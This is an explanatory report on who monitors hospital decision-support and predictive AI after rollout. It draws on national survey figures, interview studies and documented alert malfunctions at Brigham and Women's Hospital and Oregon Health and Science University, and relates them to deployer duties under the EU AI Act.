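# Who watches AI systems after rollout: evidence from hospitals and what it means for the duties of deployers

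## What hospital decision support is and what watching it involves

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings, reminders, risk scores or recommendations about a particular patient. For example, a doctor who orders penicillin for someone with a recorded allergy sees a warning on the screen, or a nurse gets a message that a patient may be getting worse. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, trace these systems back to the 1970s, when they were slow, poorly connected to other systems and often confined to academic work. Hospitals now use them routinely. Any organization that uses an AI system faces the question of who would notice if it stopped working and who could shut it down, and hospitals have had decades to encounter that question.

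### Rules, scores and where they come from

Most decision support today works through the electronic health record, the software that stores each patient's diagnoses, drugs, test results, vital signs and notes, and that doctors use to place orders. Decision support uses the data in the record and usually shows its output on the same screens.

The older kind of decision support runs on "if this, then that" rules written by people. These rules look simple but need a good deal of data. *Recommended practices for computerized clinical decision support and knowledge management* (Ash, Sittig and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a reminder to schedule a mammogram, which depends on the patient's age and sex, the date of her last mammogram, whether she already has an appointment, and whether she has had a double mastectomy or entered a hospice program. If one of those items is missing, the reminder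 can be wrong even though the rule is correct. At one site in that study, a reminder for a cholesterol test came up for a patient who had already had the test, because the laboratory result had never reached the record.

Hospitals also use scores to spot patients who are deteriorating on ordinary wards. Some of these are fixed formulas. NEWS2, the standard score for adults across NHS England, is based on expert opinion about which vital signs matter and leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. Other scores are learned, which means developers fit a model to the records of past patients to determine how much each measurement counts. Perhaps the most widely used in the United States is the Deterioration Index from Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records. At Stanford Hospital,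 it combines 31 measures from the record into a number between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*). A higher number means a higher risk that the patient will die, suffer a cardiac arrest, move to intensive care or need the rapid response team, the critical care staff who come to patients elsewhere in the hospital.

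The Deterioration Index uses ordinal logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the current wave of AI. But hospital surveys count such models as "predictive AI", so the term covers anything from a regression with a few dozen inputs to a neural network.

Few hospitals rely on a single source for these models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that among American hospitals using predictive AI, 80% had models from the vendor of their electronic record, 52% from another company and 50% from their own staff. Rules can also come from several sources. Ash, Sittig and colleagues (2015), in *Multiple perspectives on clinical decision support*, visited ten health care organizations and five companies, and describe record vendors that buy medical knowledge, such as drug databases,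 from "content vendors". Hospital analysts then adapt the result to local practice, so a single drug alert may be the work of three organizations.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, distinguishes between providers and deployers of AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses an AI system under its authority. By these definitions, Epic would be the provider of the Deterioration Index, and a hospital that switches it on would be the deployer. A hospital that builds its own model can be both, because putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". (American writers on health care often call doctors and hospitals "providers" in a different sense.) The Act gives deployers their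 own monitoring and oversight duties, which is one reason the experience of hospitals matters outside medicine.

### Three jobs

"Watching" an AI system can mean several kinds of work. In case review, a person judges a single output, as when a nurse reads an alert, looks at the patient and decides whether to act. System monitoring means checking how the system behaves across many outputs over time, for instance how many alerts it produces, how many turn out to be right, and whether either number has changed. Governance authority is the power to change, pause or retire the system.

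An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a hospital installs a deterioration score on a 30-bed ward. As at Stanford, the software recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes and alerts the patient's nurse when the score reaches 65. The ward usually gets 60 alerts a month. Then the laboratory renames one of its blood tests. The new name doesn't match the one in the score's settings, so the software treats the result as missing and fills in a normal value. Sick patients now score lower than they should, and alerts fall to 36 a month.

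The nurse who receives these alerts handles every one well. She goes to the bedside, checks the patient and calls the doctor when she needs to. But she looks after five patients on each of her 13 shifts a month, so she gets about two alerts a month before the change and about one after it. Nobody could tell that drop from chance, and nothing on her screen shows when an alert should have come but didn't.

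An analyst in the IT department can open the log of all alerts, and a chart of the monthly totals would show the fall. But her job is to keep the software running and answer requests from staff. The software is running and nobody files a request about an alert that never appeared, so she has no reason to check the log. The hospital's decision support committee could switch off the deterioration score or order a repair at its next monthly meeting. Its members decide sensibly on whatever people bring them, such as a proposal for a new alert or a complaint about an old one, but nobody brings them this score.

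Everyone in this hospital is doing their job well, but the ward has lost two alerts in five. This tool has no owner, meaning a named person or body answerable for its system monitoring and for acting on the results.

Nurses could not have closed the gap by being more careful, because even the alerts they receive are poor evidence of whether the model is working. Before Stanford switched on the Deterioration Index, its staff tested how well it predicted events 6 to 18 hours ahead in 6,232 admitted patients. They chose an alert threshold of 65 because precision and recall peaked there, both at 20%. About one alert in five was correct (the precision, or positive predictive value), and the alerts caught about one event in five (the recall). So even when the model works as it did in testing, nurses will find that about four in five of the patients it flags look fine.

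The jobs can also be split between people in such a way that an analyst who sees the fall has no power to act on it, or a committee with full power to act has no chart showing it. Someone also has to know what the log contains. Stanford's alert database included silent test alerts, which the operations team used and no nurse or doctor received. Gallo and colleagues could not reliably separate them out when they analyzed the data.

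In a real case, at Duke University's health system, different people do the different jobs. For *The algorithm journey map*, Boag, Hasan and colleagues (2024) interviewed the team that built Sepsis Watch, a neural network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Rapid response nurses review cases and call the attending physician when the predicted risk is high. Two named owners, the doctor who championed the project and a project manager from Duke's innovation team, are responsible for the tool after rollout. The team routinely checks whether the system is running and whether the volume of incoming data has changed sharply. Less often, it analyzes whether the model still performs well and whether patients are doing better. Every six months staff also update the lists that match new drugs, monitors and laboratory equipment to the model's inputs, the kind of upkeep that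 the invented ward lacked. More senior staff made the decisions, with physician leaders approving the launch and a committee of physician and nursing leaders meeting monthly during the initial rollout to settle problems.

The team had also prepared iPads for the nurses who coordinate patient flow in the emergency department. Even with all this in place, the team learned only after a few months that those nurses were too busy to use the tool. This account comes from the people who built Sepsis Watch, so it is more reliable on who was responsible for what than on how well they did it.

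### Who is who in a hospital

Titles vary between hospitals, but the roles are much the same. The chief medical information officer is a senior executive, typically a physician, who works between the medical staff and the IT department. The officer often reports to the chief medical officer, the chief information officer or both, according to *The Case for the Anesthesiologist-Informaticist*, and may have clinical oversight of the electronic record. A decision support committee, usually a mix of clinicians, administrators and technology staff, approves new alerts and considers requests to change existing ones. IT analysts, many of them with clinical training, build and alter the alerts.

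Department heads run the units where the alerts arrive and control the time of the staff who must answer them. That control can matter more than the software. Duke's rapid response nurses at first belonged to the cardiology service, which was not primarily responsible for the quality of sepsis care. Hospital leaders had to create a new program and move the nurses into it before the nurses' managers had much reason to care about the sepsis tool.

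Quality and safety staff track what happens to patients. At Stanford, the quality team kept the registry of rapid response calls and cardiac arrests, while the alerts were stored in an operations database. Anyone checking whether the alerts are right has to link the two.

The vendor can change the model itself. In practice, the division between vendor and hospital is unclear. Ash and colleagues found that many sites had at least one person on the premises whom the record vendor paid or had formerly employed, and that these people often felt torn between vendor and hospital. Some hospitals and clinics had handed nearly all their IT work to the vendor. One site had trouble reporting on its own decision support because the vendor kept the data in a proprietary format. The vendors held that they do not practice medicine and that clinicians are responsible for decisions about patients. This position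 addresses case review but not who should check the alerts as a whole.

Some hospitals are also adding a chief health AI officer. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, describes this emerging role. The officer would vet new models, monitor existing ones and phase out those that perform badly. One office would then handle system monitoring and hold much of the governance authority.

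Job titles don't reliably show who does the monitoring. In *A qualitative study of the activities performed by people*, Wright, Ash and colleagues (2014) observed seven sites with a history of excellence in decision support and sorted the work into 18 activities, including monitoring, training users and buying products. Every site did all 18, but the sites divided them into roles very differently. Some had whole departments for a single activity, while some smaller sites had one person doing everything, according to a passage from the study quoted by the trade outlet Fierce Healthcare.

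### How the committees arose

Much of what researchers know about early governance outside the big teaching hospitals comes from a 2012 study by Ash and colleagues. Between December 2007 and February 2009, they visited two community hospitals and five outpatient organizations, interviewed staff and spent 194 hours watching clinicians at work. Computerized ordering was still rare. Only 6.9% of American community hospitals reported having even a basic system.

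All seven organizations had formal structures for managing decision support. The more mature ones had several layers of committees, and bigger decisions went to higher layers. The expert panel that reviewed the findings advised hospitals to reuse existing committees where they could, such as the quality committee or the pharmacy and therapeutics committee, which oversees the use of medicines. The pharmacy committee was a natural candidate because new drugs often prompted new alerts. The panel also expected that many hospitals would have to modify these committees or set up new ones as the number of alerts grew.

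The committees focused on priorities and requests and left measurement for later. Staff at one site said they were only now starting to track override rates (how often clinicians dismiss an alert without doing what it suggests), and the sites that did no monitoring said they planned to begin soon. Organizations that had built up a lot of decision support tended to lose track of what they had. Sites did have the power to turn alerts off. One had turned off all its alerts and planned to bring them back condition by condition and clinic by clinic, after a task force had reviewed the logic of each.

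The researchers picked these sites for their good reputations, so ordinary hospitals of the time probably had less in place. Hospitals have continued to build on existing committees. Kedar Mate, a former head of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement who now has a company in the field, said in Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Year in Review* that most health systems began by adding an AI subcommittee to the committee that governed their other technology. He considers this inadequate because the models underlying an AI tool change over time, and a hospital may not know that performance has slipped unless it checks regularly.

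### Why hospitals, and a caution about the evidence

Hospitals are a good place to study how AI systems are watched after rollout. Their software logs alerts, and often the responses to them, so researchers can count from the records. The users are trained professionals with a duty to their patients, so it is hard to attribute a missed alert to indifference. Medicine also has a large research literature and a tradition of publishing on its own errors.

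Much of the older evidence, however, concerns systems that follow fixed rules. Sutton and colleagues wrote in 2020 that learned systems were not yet in widespread use. By 2024, 71% of the hospitals Chang and colleagues surveyed used predictive AI, and nearly a third of American hospitals also had generative AI in the record, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

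An analyst can test a rule by entering an allergy for a made-up patient, ordering the drug and seeing whether the warning appears. The same kind of test on a risk score shows that it produces a number, but not whether the number is accurate. A predicted risk of 30% isn't wrong just because the patient stays well, so checking the score's accuracy requires the results of many patients. A learned model can also become less accurate without being altered, because the patients or the hospital's ways of working have changed. The older studies probably apply best to failures that rules and models share, such as a renamed test or a missing result, and to how people respond to a stream of alerts. They are a poorer guide to a slow loss of accuracy.

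## Who is responsible for monitoring in hospitals

Someone has to regularly check a model against what happened to patients. The best national figures on whether hospitals do this come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospitals' information technology. In 2024 the association asked for the first time whether hospitals monitored their predictive models after rollout and who was accountable for evaluating them. A federal office that helps pay for the survey published the answers in September 2025, in the same brief that reported that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI.

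### What hospitals reported in 2024

Chang and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals using predictive AI reported "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" of at least a few models, but only 58% reported it for all or most of their models. The association also asked about tests for accuracy and for bias, meaning whether a model works worse for some patient groups than for others.

| What hospitals checked with their own data, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know | No models (by subtraction) |
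|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% | 3% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% | 5% |
| Monitoring after rollout | 58% | 20% | 18% | 3% |

Nearly all the hospitals that didn't report monitoring their models answered "don't know" rather than saying they monitored none. This is odd, because the association wanted the survey answered by the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone checks the models, perhaps nobody does, or perhaps a department does so without telling the officer. Either way, the executive in charge of the software isn't receiving the results.

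A hospital could also count as a "yes" with very little monitoring. The association asked what share of models the hospital had evaluated with its own data. A single comparison three months after launch counted as much as a chart an analyst reads every week, and hospitals didn't have to say what they measured or whether anyone acted on it. So the share of hospitals that check their models repeatedly is probably below 79%, although some of the "don't know" hospitals may check repeatedly too.

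Only 51% of hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to adjust for differences between hospitals that did and didn't respond, such as size, ownership and region. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, used the same surveys and found that the hospitals that didn't respond were more often small, rural and outside any health system. Weighting can correct for those differences, but it wouldn't correct for hospitals skipping the survey because they had little monitoring to report.

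Monitoring also varies a lot by type of hospital. In an online appendix, ASTP, the federal office behind the brief, reports rates of 38% at independent hospitals and 62% at members of multi-hospital systems. The rate was 47% at "critical access" hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are far from any other hospital, and 65% at hospitals with 400 beds or more. (These rates appear to count only hospitals that monitored all or most models, since they center on 58%.) Part of the gap may come from how large systems answer. The question covers data from "your hospital or health system", so one check at headquarters on pooled data could count for every hospital in the group, even though a model that does well on the pooled data can still fail at one of them.

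### Why other published figures look lower

Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed the 2023 survey in *Health Affairs* and found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. Chang and colleagues report 80% and 73% for the same year. Comparing the *Health Affairs* accuracy figure with the government's 82% for 2024 would suggest a rise of 21 percentage points in one year, while using Chang and colleagues' figure would suggest a rise of 2 points.

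Most of the difference comes from how the researchers count. Chang and colleagues' higher figures include hospitals that tested only some or a few of their models. Counting only hospitals that tested all or most lowers their 2023 figures to 63% and 44%, very close to those in *Health Affairs*. Huang and colleagues got 62.6% and 45% with the stricter count. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) also counts a hospital as evaluating its predictive AI only if it evaluated most or all of it. Nong worked on both that paper and the *Health Affairs* one, which almost certainly used the same rule. The remaining two-point difference on accuracy may come from weighting or from how each team treated blank answers.

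Between 2023 and 2024, testing grew mainly because hospitals tested more of their models. The share testing all or most of them rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias, while the share testing any rose by only one or two percentage points.

The two ways of counting still cause confusion. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, reports that "only 58.1%" of American hospitals monitored after rollout in 2024. That figure includes only hospitals that monitored all or most of their models, and another 20% monitored some or a few. Even the higher figures are self-reported. Nong and colleagues warned that excitement about AI and concern about bias may have led hospitals to overstate how much they used or evaluated it, MedTech Dive reported.

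The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) repeats the earlier questions about monitoring predictive models and adds a separate set for generative AI. The results published so far cover adoption. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 69% used predictive AI. The 69% is not comparable with the 71% for 2024, because the 2025 figure includes tools outside the electronic record and counts "don't know" as not using AI, while the 2024 figure covers only tools in the record and excludes "don't know" answers.

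The share of hospitals using generative AI in their health record systems rose from about a third in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The most common use was software that drafts a doctor's notes from a recording of the visit. Hospitals therefore have many more systems to monitor than in 2024, and the latest published monitoring figures don't cover the newer systems. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept questions on AI in this year's questionnaire.

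### Whom hospitals hold accountable

The association also asked hospitals who was accountable for evaluating predictive models, allowing more than one answer. Chang and colleagues report that 66% named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60% department leaders, 56% a decision support committee or other general committee, 55% a senior executive, and 41% IT staff. Only 3% chose "none of the above".

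Most hospitals named more than one body as responsible for monitoring. By ASTP's count, 23% named one body and 58% named three or more, including 13% that named all five. The average was almost three. Even hospitals that named only one may not have a specific person responsible for each tool, because that body could be a committee of 15 people overseeing 40 models.

The question was about who is accountable for evaluation, not who does it. IT staff came last, yet they are often the ones who can open the alert logs. In many hospitals they may well analyze the data while a committee is accountable for the result, or they may never have been asked to. "Evaluating" also covers testing a product before purchase, so a hospital could check the box for the AI committee because that committee approves new tools, even if it never looks at them again.

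Finance chiefs' answers were less reassuring. In 2024, only 41% of those surveyed at health systems said they had any AI governance process, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. By the second quarter of 2025, the share had reached 70%. These answers don't contradict the hospital survey, because the executives answered for a different group of organizations and for AI of every kind. However, respondents can more easily check a box for an existing committee than describe a process.

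### Failures found by chance

Interviews give more detail about day-to-day monitoring. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 people who work on AI in health care. Ten were clinical informaticists, who specialize in medical information systems, five were legal or ethics experts, three were clinicians and three were computer scientists.

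Nearly all of them knew that models can get worse over time, and most could describe a particular failure. In almost every case, somebody had found the problem by chance or during an improvised check. One computer scientist had worked in an IT department where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. The problem was discovered only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. This was a laboratory system, not an AI model, and the story rests on one person's memory. Still, any model that used those results would have received wrong inputs throughout that time.

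A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic center recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". The center then decided to check at least once a year. Another informaticist described deploying a tool and checking its performance "some time point down the road" to see whether it matched the published results. Some teams had dashboards, and one set thresholds for drift and tried retraining its models when drift exceeded them. But interviewees who described such careful procedures also called them "pie in the sky". Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured program for maintaining AI, even at large academic institutions that build it.

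These accounts are compatible with the 79% in the national survey, because a hospital that checks each model once a year, or checked each one only once after launch, could truthfully report that it monitors all of them.

When Owens and colleagues asked who should do the monitoring, people were often unsure or pointed to somebody else. One computer scientist doubted that it was the job of machine learning researchers, who already have too much to master, and thought that old software had already overwhelmed hospital IT teams. The computer scientist could think of no natural fit and suggested a new, well-paid role. Another agreed that IT departments were too busy "keeping the lights on". A legal expert feared that hospitals would leave it all to the physician, like a soccer team that sends everyone off the field except the goalie.

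Staff who use these tools on the ward can't easily make up for a lack of monitoring. One informaticist explained that a nurse might notice a tool doing badly for a certain kind of patient, and another nurse might notice the same thing months later. Each case would look like a one-off unless somebody connected them.

Owens and colleagues describe a "responsibility vacuum" in which several professions help put a model into use, but nobody takes responsibility for maintaining it. The study is good evidence that this happens, but its sample makes it unreliable for estimating how often. The researchers recruited people through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals, and everyone they interviewed did some academic research. These people probably hear about more AI failures than most hospital staff do. The sample also has no separate category for hospital IT staff or nurses. The published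 quotations include other people's opinions about whether IT could do this work, but no response from an IT department.

### Whether hospitals gain from not knowing

Owens and colleagues go further and argue that institutions benefit from the vacuum. They draw on the sociologist Linsey McGoey's idea of strategic ignorance, in which organizations avoid learning things that would be damaging to know. If a hospital monitors a model and discovers that it has harmed patients, the hospital has to repair it, tell people and perhaps face lawsuits. Without monitoring, the hospital can claim ignorance, and the law doesn't always hold institutions liable for harms they say they didn't know about. Hospitals also gain much less prestige from maintaining AI tools than from adopting new ones.

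The interviews support the claim about priorities. One informaticist said that people "really, really know very well" about the flaws in their models but don't want to be "left behind". Since the problem is common knowledge, ignorance of drift can't explain the lack of monitoring. The claim about liability has weaker support. No interviewee quoted in the study describes a hospital that decided against monitoring to protect itself from liability, and a shortage of money and staff would lead to much the same behavior.

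The national survey fits a shortage of analysts somewhat better than a wish to avoid bad news. Large hospitals and members of health systems, which can usually afford more analysts, report more monitoring. For-profit hospitals, which one might expect to be especially keen to avoid bad news, report the most, at 81%. But these are the hospitals' own reports, and a hospital that wanted to protect itself would also have a reason to say that it monitors. Hospitals also benefit less from not looking where the law treats a failure to monitor as a breach of duty.

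### Vendor or hospital

Hospitals can also look to the vendor for monitoring. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) asked ten radiologists in Europe and six in the United States how they monitored AI that analyzes medical images. Ten of the 16 weren't monitoring it yet, largely because their projects were still in early testing. The usual method was to manually compare the AI's results on past scans with the radiologists' reports, though many had tried this only in early testing.

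The general view was that vendors and hospitals should share responsibility for monitoring. Several radiologists gave hospitals more of it, because hospitals and their doctors owe patients a duty of care. One didn't want to leave vendors "to mark their own homework". Some sharing is hard to avoid, because vendors have a legal duty to track how their products perform after sale, but hospitals have the scans and reports that would reveal an error. Vendors may need patient data to do their part, and agreeing on what the hospital can share takes time.

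Hospitals and vendors can therefore each wait for the other to act. One American radiologist said the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to send feedback. The same radiologist wanted a definition of an "AI adverse event", because it was unclear what to report without one. By contrast, doctors have an established process for reporting harm from a drug.

Hospitals often set aside no hours for monitoring. One European radiologist did the work voluntarily, without pay or recognized time. Some departments had a button for users to record whether they agreed with the AI. Another radiologist pointed out that some people don't click it, and those who do often click it for errors and skip normal scans. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the resulting individual case reviews.

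Governance was also uneven. In Britain, a hospital trust (the NHS body that runs one or more hospitals) and its regional imaging network may each have their own AI strategy. One radiologist said many trusts still had no AI committee.

Chow and colleagues approached 36 radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, and 16 took part. Ordinary departments probably had even less monitoring in place at the time of the interviews, in spring 2024. The interviewer already knew nine of the participants and was then working for a radiology AI company.

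### One owner or several

The argument that hospitals make monitoring worse by holding so many bodies accountable starts with the work involved. Somebody has to pull the model's alert log, match it with patient outcomes, compare the result with earlier ones and tell a person who can act. This takes time from other duties, as the unpaid radiologist found.

When a team delays a software repair, staff complain the same day. No one complains if it skips a monitoring check, so a busy team will put off the check first.

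Members of a single accountable committee at least know that nobody else will do the check, but when four bodies are accountable, each can reasonably assume that another is doing it and expects only part of the blame if nobody does. One computer scientist advised Owens and colleagues to assemble a team with many viewpoints so that, if the decision proves wrong, "you can all share the blame together". Asking nurses and patients for their views is sensible, but spreading the blame also gives each member less reason to check. By this argument, monitoring can go undone even in a hospital that checked all five boxes.

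This last step has the least evidence behind it. None of these studies compares monitoring in hospitals that have one accountable body with monitoring in hospitals that have several. Researchers could do so with the 2024 survey, which has each hospital's answers on both accountability and monitoring, but Chang and colleagues report the two separately. Researchers would also have to control for hospital size, since big health systems probably have both more committees and more analysts.

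Chang and colleagues view the overlap more favorably. They compare it to the "three lines of defense" that banks use for their quantitative models. Broadly, the front-line staff who use a model watch it from day to day, a risk management team tests and challenges it, and internal auditors check that the others did their jobs.

Hospitals have good reasons not to rely on one person to monitor a model. An informaticist told Owens and colleagues that the junior engineers on the informaticist's team soon leave for better-paid jobs after the team trains them. If one of them was the only person monitoring a model, the monitoring stops. An owner may also be slow to report that a favorite project has stopped working. At Duke, for example, one of the two owners of Sepsis Watch is the doctor who championed it.

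But a bank's lines of defense have different jobs, and the hospital survey doesn't show whether the bodies that hospitals named do too. Suppose two hospitals each have a ward like the invented one from earlier, where a renamed blood test cuts the deterioration score's alerts from 60 a month to 36. Both hospitals tell the association that their AI committee, department leaders, a senior executive and IT staff are all accountable.

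In one hospital, IT staff, a committee, the department and an executive are all accountable for "AI performance" in general. When the system has a fault, IT staff have the log but assume the committee would ask if it wanted to see it. The committee assumes the department would complain if something were wrong. The department's nurses see nothing unusual, the executive has heard no bad news, and the fault continues.

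In the other hospital, an analyst charts the alerts every month and sends the chart to the head of the department, who owns the score and must explain any unusual month. If alerts occur independently of one another, chance alone would keep most months between about 45 and 75 alerts, so a count of 36 would stand out in the first full month. The committee can pause the score or order a repair. The executive gets a list of every tool whose chart didn't arrive, so the score would appear on that list if the analyst quit and nobody sent the chart.

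Both hospitals would give the association the same answers. The second has several accountable bodies, as a bank does, but assigns each task to one named person. One of Owens and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that hospital laboratories in the United States already work somewhat like this. Each must have a director, who can delegate tasks but remains the single point of contact.

The American Medical Association also assigns separate responsibilities for clinical AI to physicians, developers and health care organizations in an issue brief, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. A hospital would still have to decide who on its staff carries out its share. The 2025 survey is unlikely to show how many hospitals have done so, because they again select every body accountable for evaluating AI but don't report what each one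 does.

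## Alerts that stopped working without anyone noticing

An owner who checks an alert regularly is looking for malfunctions. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) defines these as cases where decision support "does not function as it was designed or expected to". This includes alerts that appear for the wrong patients or fail to appear, but not correct alerts that a doctor dismisses.

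Researchers investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had written its own outpatient record software, so the researchers could read the source code, search the logs and question the developers. It also had advanced tools for managing its alerts, so it was probably better equipped than most hospitals to catch a fault.

### A drug code changes

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, commonly makes the thyroid gland underactive. Brigham wanted patients who take it to have a thyroid test every year. An alert suggested the test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and hadn't been tested in the past 12 months.

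In February 2013 one of the researchers, Adam Wright, was demonstrating the record software and chose this alert as an example. It didn't appear for several test patients whose records showed that they had taken amiodarone for more than a year without a thyroid test. Wright and the staff who maintained the alerts traced the fault to November 2009, when somebody changed the software's internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099. Nobody had updated the alert, which still searched for 40. Staff corrected the alert the day after they found the problem, more than three years after the code changed.

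The fault was hard to see because the alert never stopped completely. It still worked for patients who were already taking amiodarone in November 2009, whose records kept the code 40, but it missed patients who started later and had the code 7099. Patients aren't due for the alert until they have taken the drug for a year, so no alerts were missed until late 2010. From then on the number of alerts fell slowly, as patients with the old code came off the drug and new patients started it. A single edit elsewhere in the software caused this decline, although it looks like drift, in which a model gets worse because patients or practice change.

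To estimate the loss, the researchers fitted a linear model to the number of times the alert appeared each day before and after the fault, allowing for growth over time and quiet weekends. Projected across the period of the fault, the model predicted 33,293 alerts. Only 23,519 appeared, so about 9,774, or 29%, were missing. Since none were missing in the first year, the loss over the rest of the period must have been nearer 40%. The number of patients affected is smaller than the number of missing alerts, because the alert could appear many times for one person.

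Doctors had little chance of spotting this because the alert still appeared for some patients, and when it didn't, the obvious explanation was that the patient had already had the test.

### More than two years without a lead reminder

After this accidental discovery, the team graphed the firings of all 201 active alerts and inspected the graphs by eye. The one that stood out immediately reminded clinicians to order a blood lead test for children aged 23 to 29 months who had no result from the previous six months. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. The alert's firings dropped abruptly in 2009, then stopped, and resumed abruptly in 2011, while the reminders for one-, three- and four-year-olds continued as usual.

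Finding the cause took much longer than noticing the gap. Staff were supposed to record every change to an alert in a separate database, but it showed no changes to this alert since 2006. The researchers read the source code and discovered an automatic log of edits that few people knew about, but a bug in the log kept them from working out what had changed when. They eventually asked for old backup tapes and compared the rule before and after it broke. Someone had added two conditions, for the patient's sex and smoking status, without specifying which values should count. The software treated each blank condition as false, so the alert could never fire.

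Wright and colleagues suspect that an analyst meant to edit a different alert and opened this one by mistake. If so, the analyst would have tested the other alert, and the hospital had no routine for retesting alerts that nobody meant to change. Somebody later removed the two conditions, again without recording it. That person may have noticed the fault or only been tidying up.

The alert was broken for 850 days, and the researchers estimate that it failed to fire 176,708 times, about 208 times a day. Far fewer children were affected, because the software normally generated the alert again whenever a new user opened a child's chart or someone changed the chart.

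### Users report noise

The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts. One began with a software upgrade that the hospital considered low-risk. The upgrade included a small change to make the code easier to maintain, which was not supposed to affect the reminders. But many kinds of reminders then appeared for patients they didn't apply to, often several times. A healthy two-month-old boy's record showed reminders for a mammogram, a Pap smear and cholesterol screening. Many users reported the problem immediately.

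The fourth alert suggested aspirin or another antiplatelet drug for patients with coronary artery disease who weren't taking one. It relied on a separate service to identify which drugs were antiplatelets. After a server restart, a database fault caused that service to classify no drugs as antiplatelets. The alert then fired for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already on aspirin. Users began complaining almost at once, but the teams involved took nearly three weeks to find and fix the cause.

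| Alert at Brigham | Cause | Estimated error in firings | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Drug code changed | 9,774 missing | Over 3 years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Stray conditions in the rule | 176,708 missing | 850 days | Researchers graphed old data |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra | A few days | Users reported it |
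| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | Outside service failed | 69,592 extra | 19 days | Users reported it |

Clinicians can often tell when an alert on the screen is wrong. A missing alert is harder to report, because a clinician would have to remember that it exists, work out that this patient qualifies, and rule out every legitimate reason for it not to appear. Case review can therefore reveal many false alerts, but to find missing ones, like those on the invented ward, someone has to count how often the alert fires.

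User reports can also fail to reach the right people. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users often knew about malfunctions while the hospital's safety and quality leaders and its software developers mostly didn't. A legal duty that begins only when a hospital learns of a problem might not have applied to the amiodarone alert before 2013.

### What 29 information officers had seen

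The researchers found only two published reports of similar malfunctions, both more than 20 years old. To see whether Brigham was unusual, they surveyed the mailing list of a professional association for chief medical information officers and other physicians in charge of health IT. Twenty-nine officers answered, and 27 of them had experienced at least one malfunction. Eleven said they had four or more a year. The most common contributing factors were upgrades to the record software and changes to codes or data fields, each named by 18 officers.

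Among the officers, 83% had learned of malfunctions from user reports, and 48% had noticed one while using the system themselves (they could choose more than one answer). Only 31% had found one through ongoing testing, and 21% by reviewing reports on how their decision support was performing. None was totally confident that the hospital's procedures would prevent or detect every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 officers were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

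This sample can't show how common malfunctions are. Officers who had seen one were probably more likely to answer an open invitation, which would make 27 out of 29 too high. But they could report only the malfunctions that somebody had found, and if users find most of them, the ones users don't notice are underrepresented. The survey does make it unlikely that these failures were limited to Brigham's homemade software. Of the 50 most recent posters to the mailing list who worked at health care organizations, 49 were at organizations with commercial record systems.

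### Four malfunctions in Oregon

Better evidence on commercial systems comes from *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017). The study covered 226 alerts over five years at Oregon Health and Science University, a 576-bed hospital that uses Epic's software. Counting each month that an alert was active as one alert-month, the total was 8,300 alert-months.

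Kassakian inspected a graph of each alert's history and marked 21 as suspicious. A second reviewer classified ten of the graphs without knowing Kassakian's verdicts and agreed on all ten. The team then searched edit records and work logs and talked to analysts, pharmacists and clinical departments. They confirmed four malfunctions, none of which analysts or users had previously identified. Eight of the other suspicious graphs had innocent explanations, and nine remained unexplained.

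In three of the four cases, alerts stopped firing when they should have. One case involved enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The hospital wanted doctors to order it through a standard set of orders that recorded who was managing the treatment, so it put a dummy entry for the drug on the ordering list. Choosing that entry triggered an alert that led to the standard orders. The alert was interruptive, meaning doctors had to answer or dismiss it before they could continue working. In 2015, during routine maintenance, pharmacy staff made a new list with the real drug on it. Doctors then picked the real drug, which didn't trigger the alert. After years of firing roughly 60 to 100 times a month, the alert fired fewer than 10 times a month. It still fired occasionally because some doctors had saved the dummy entry in their personal lists.

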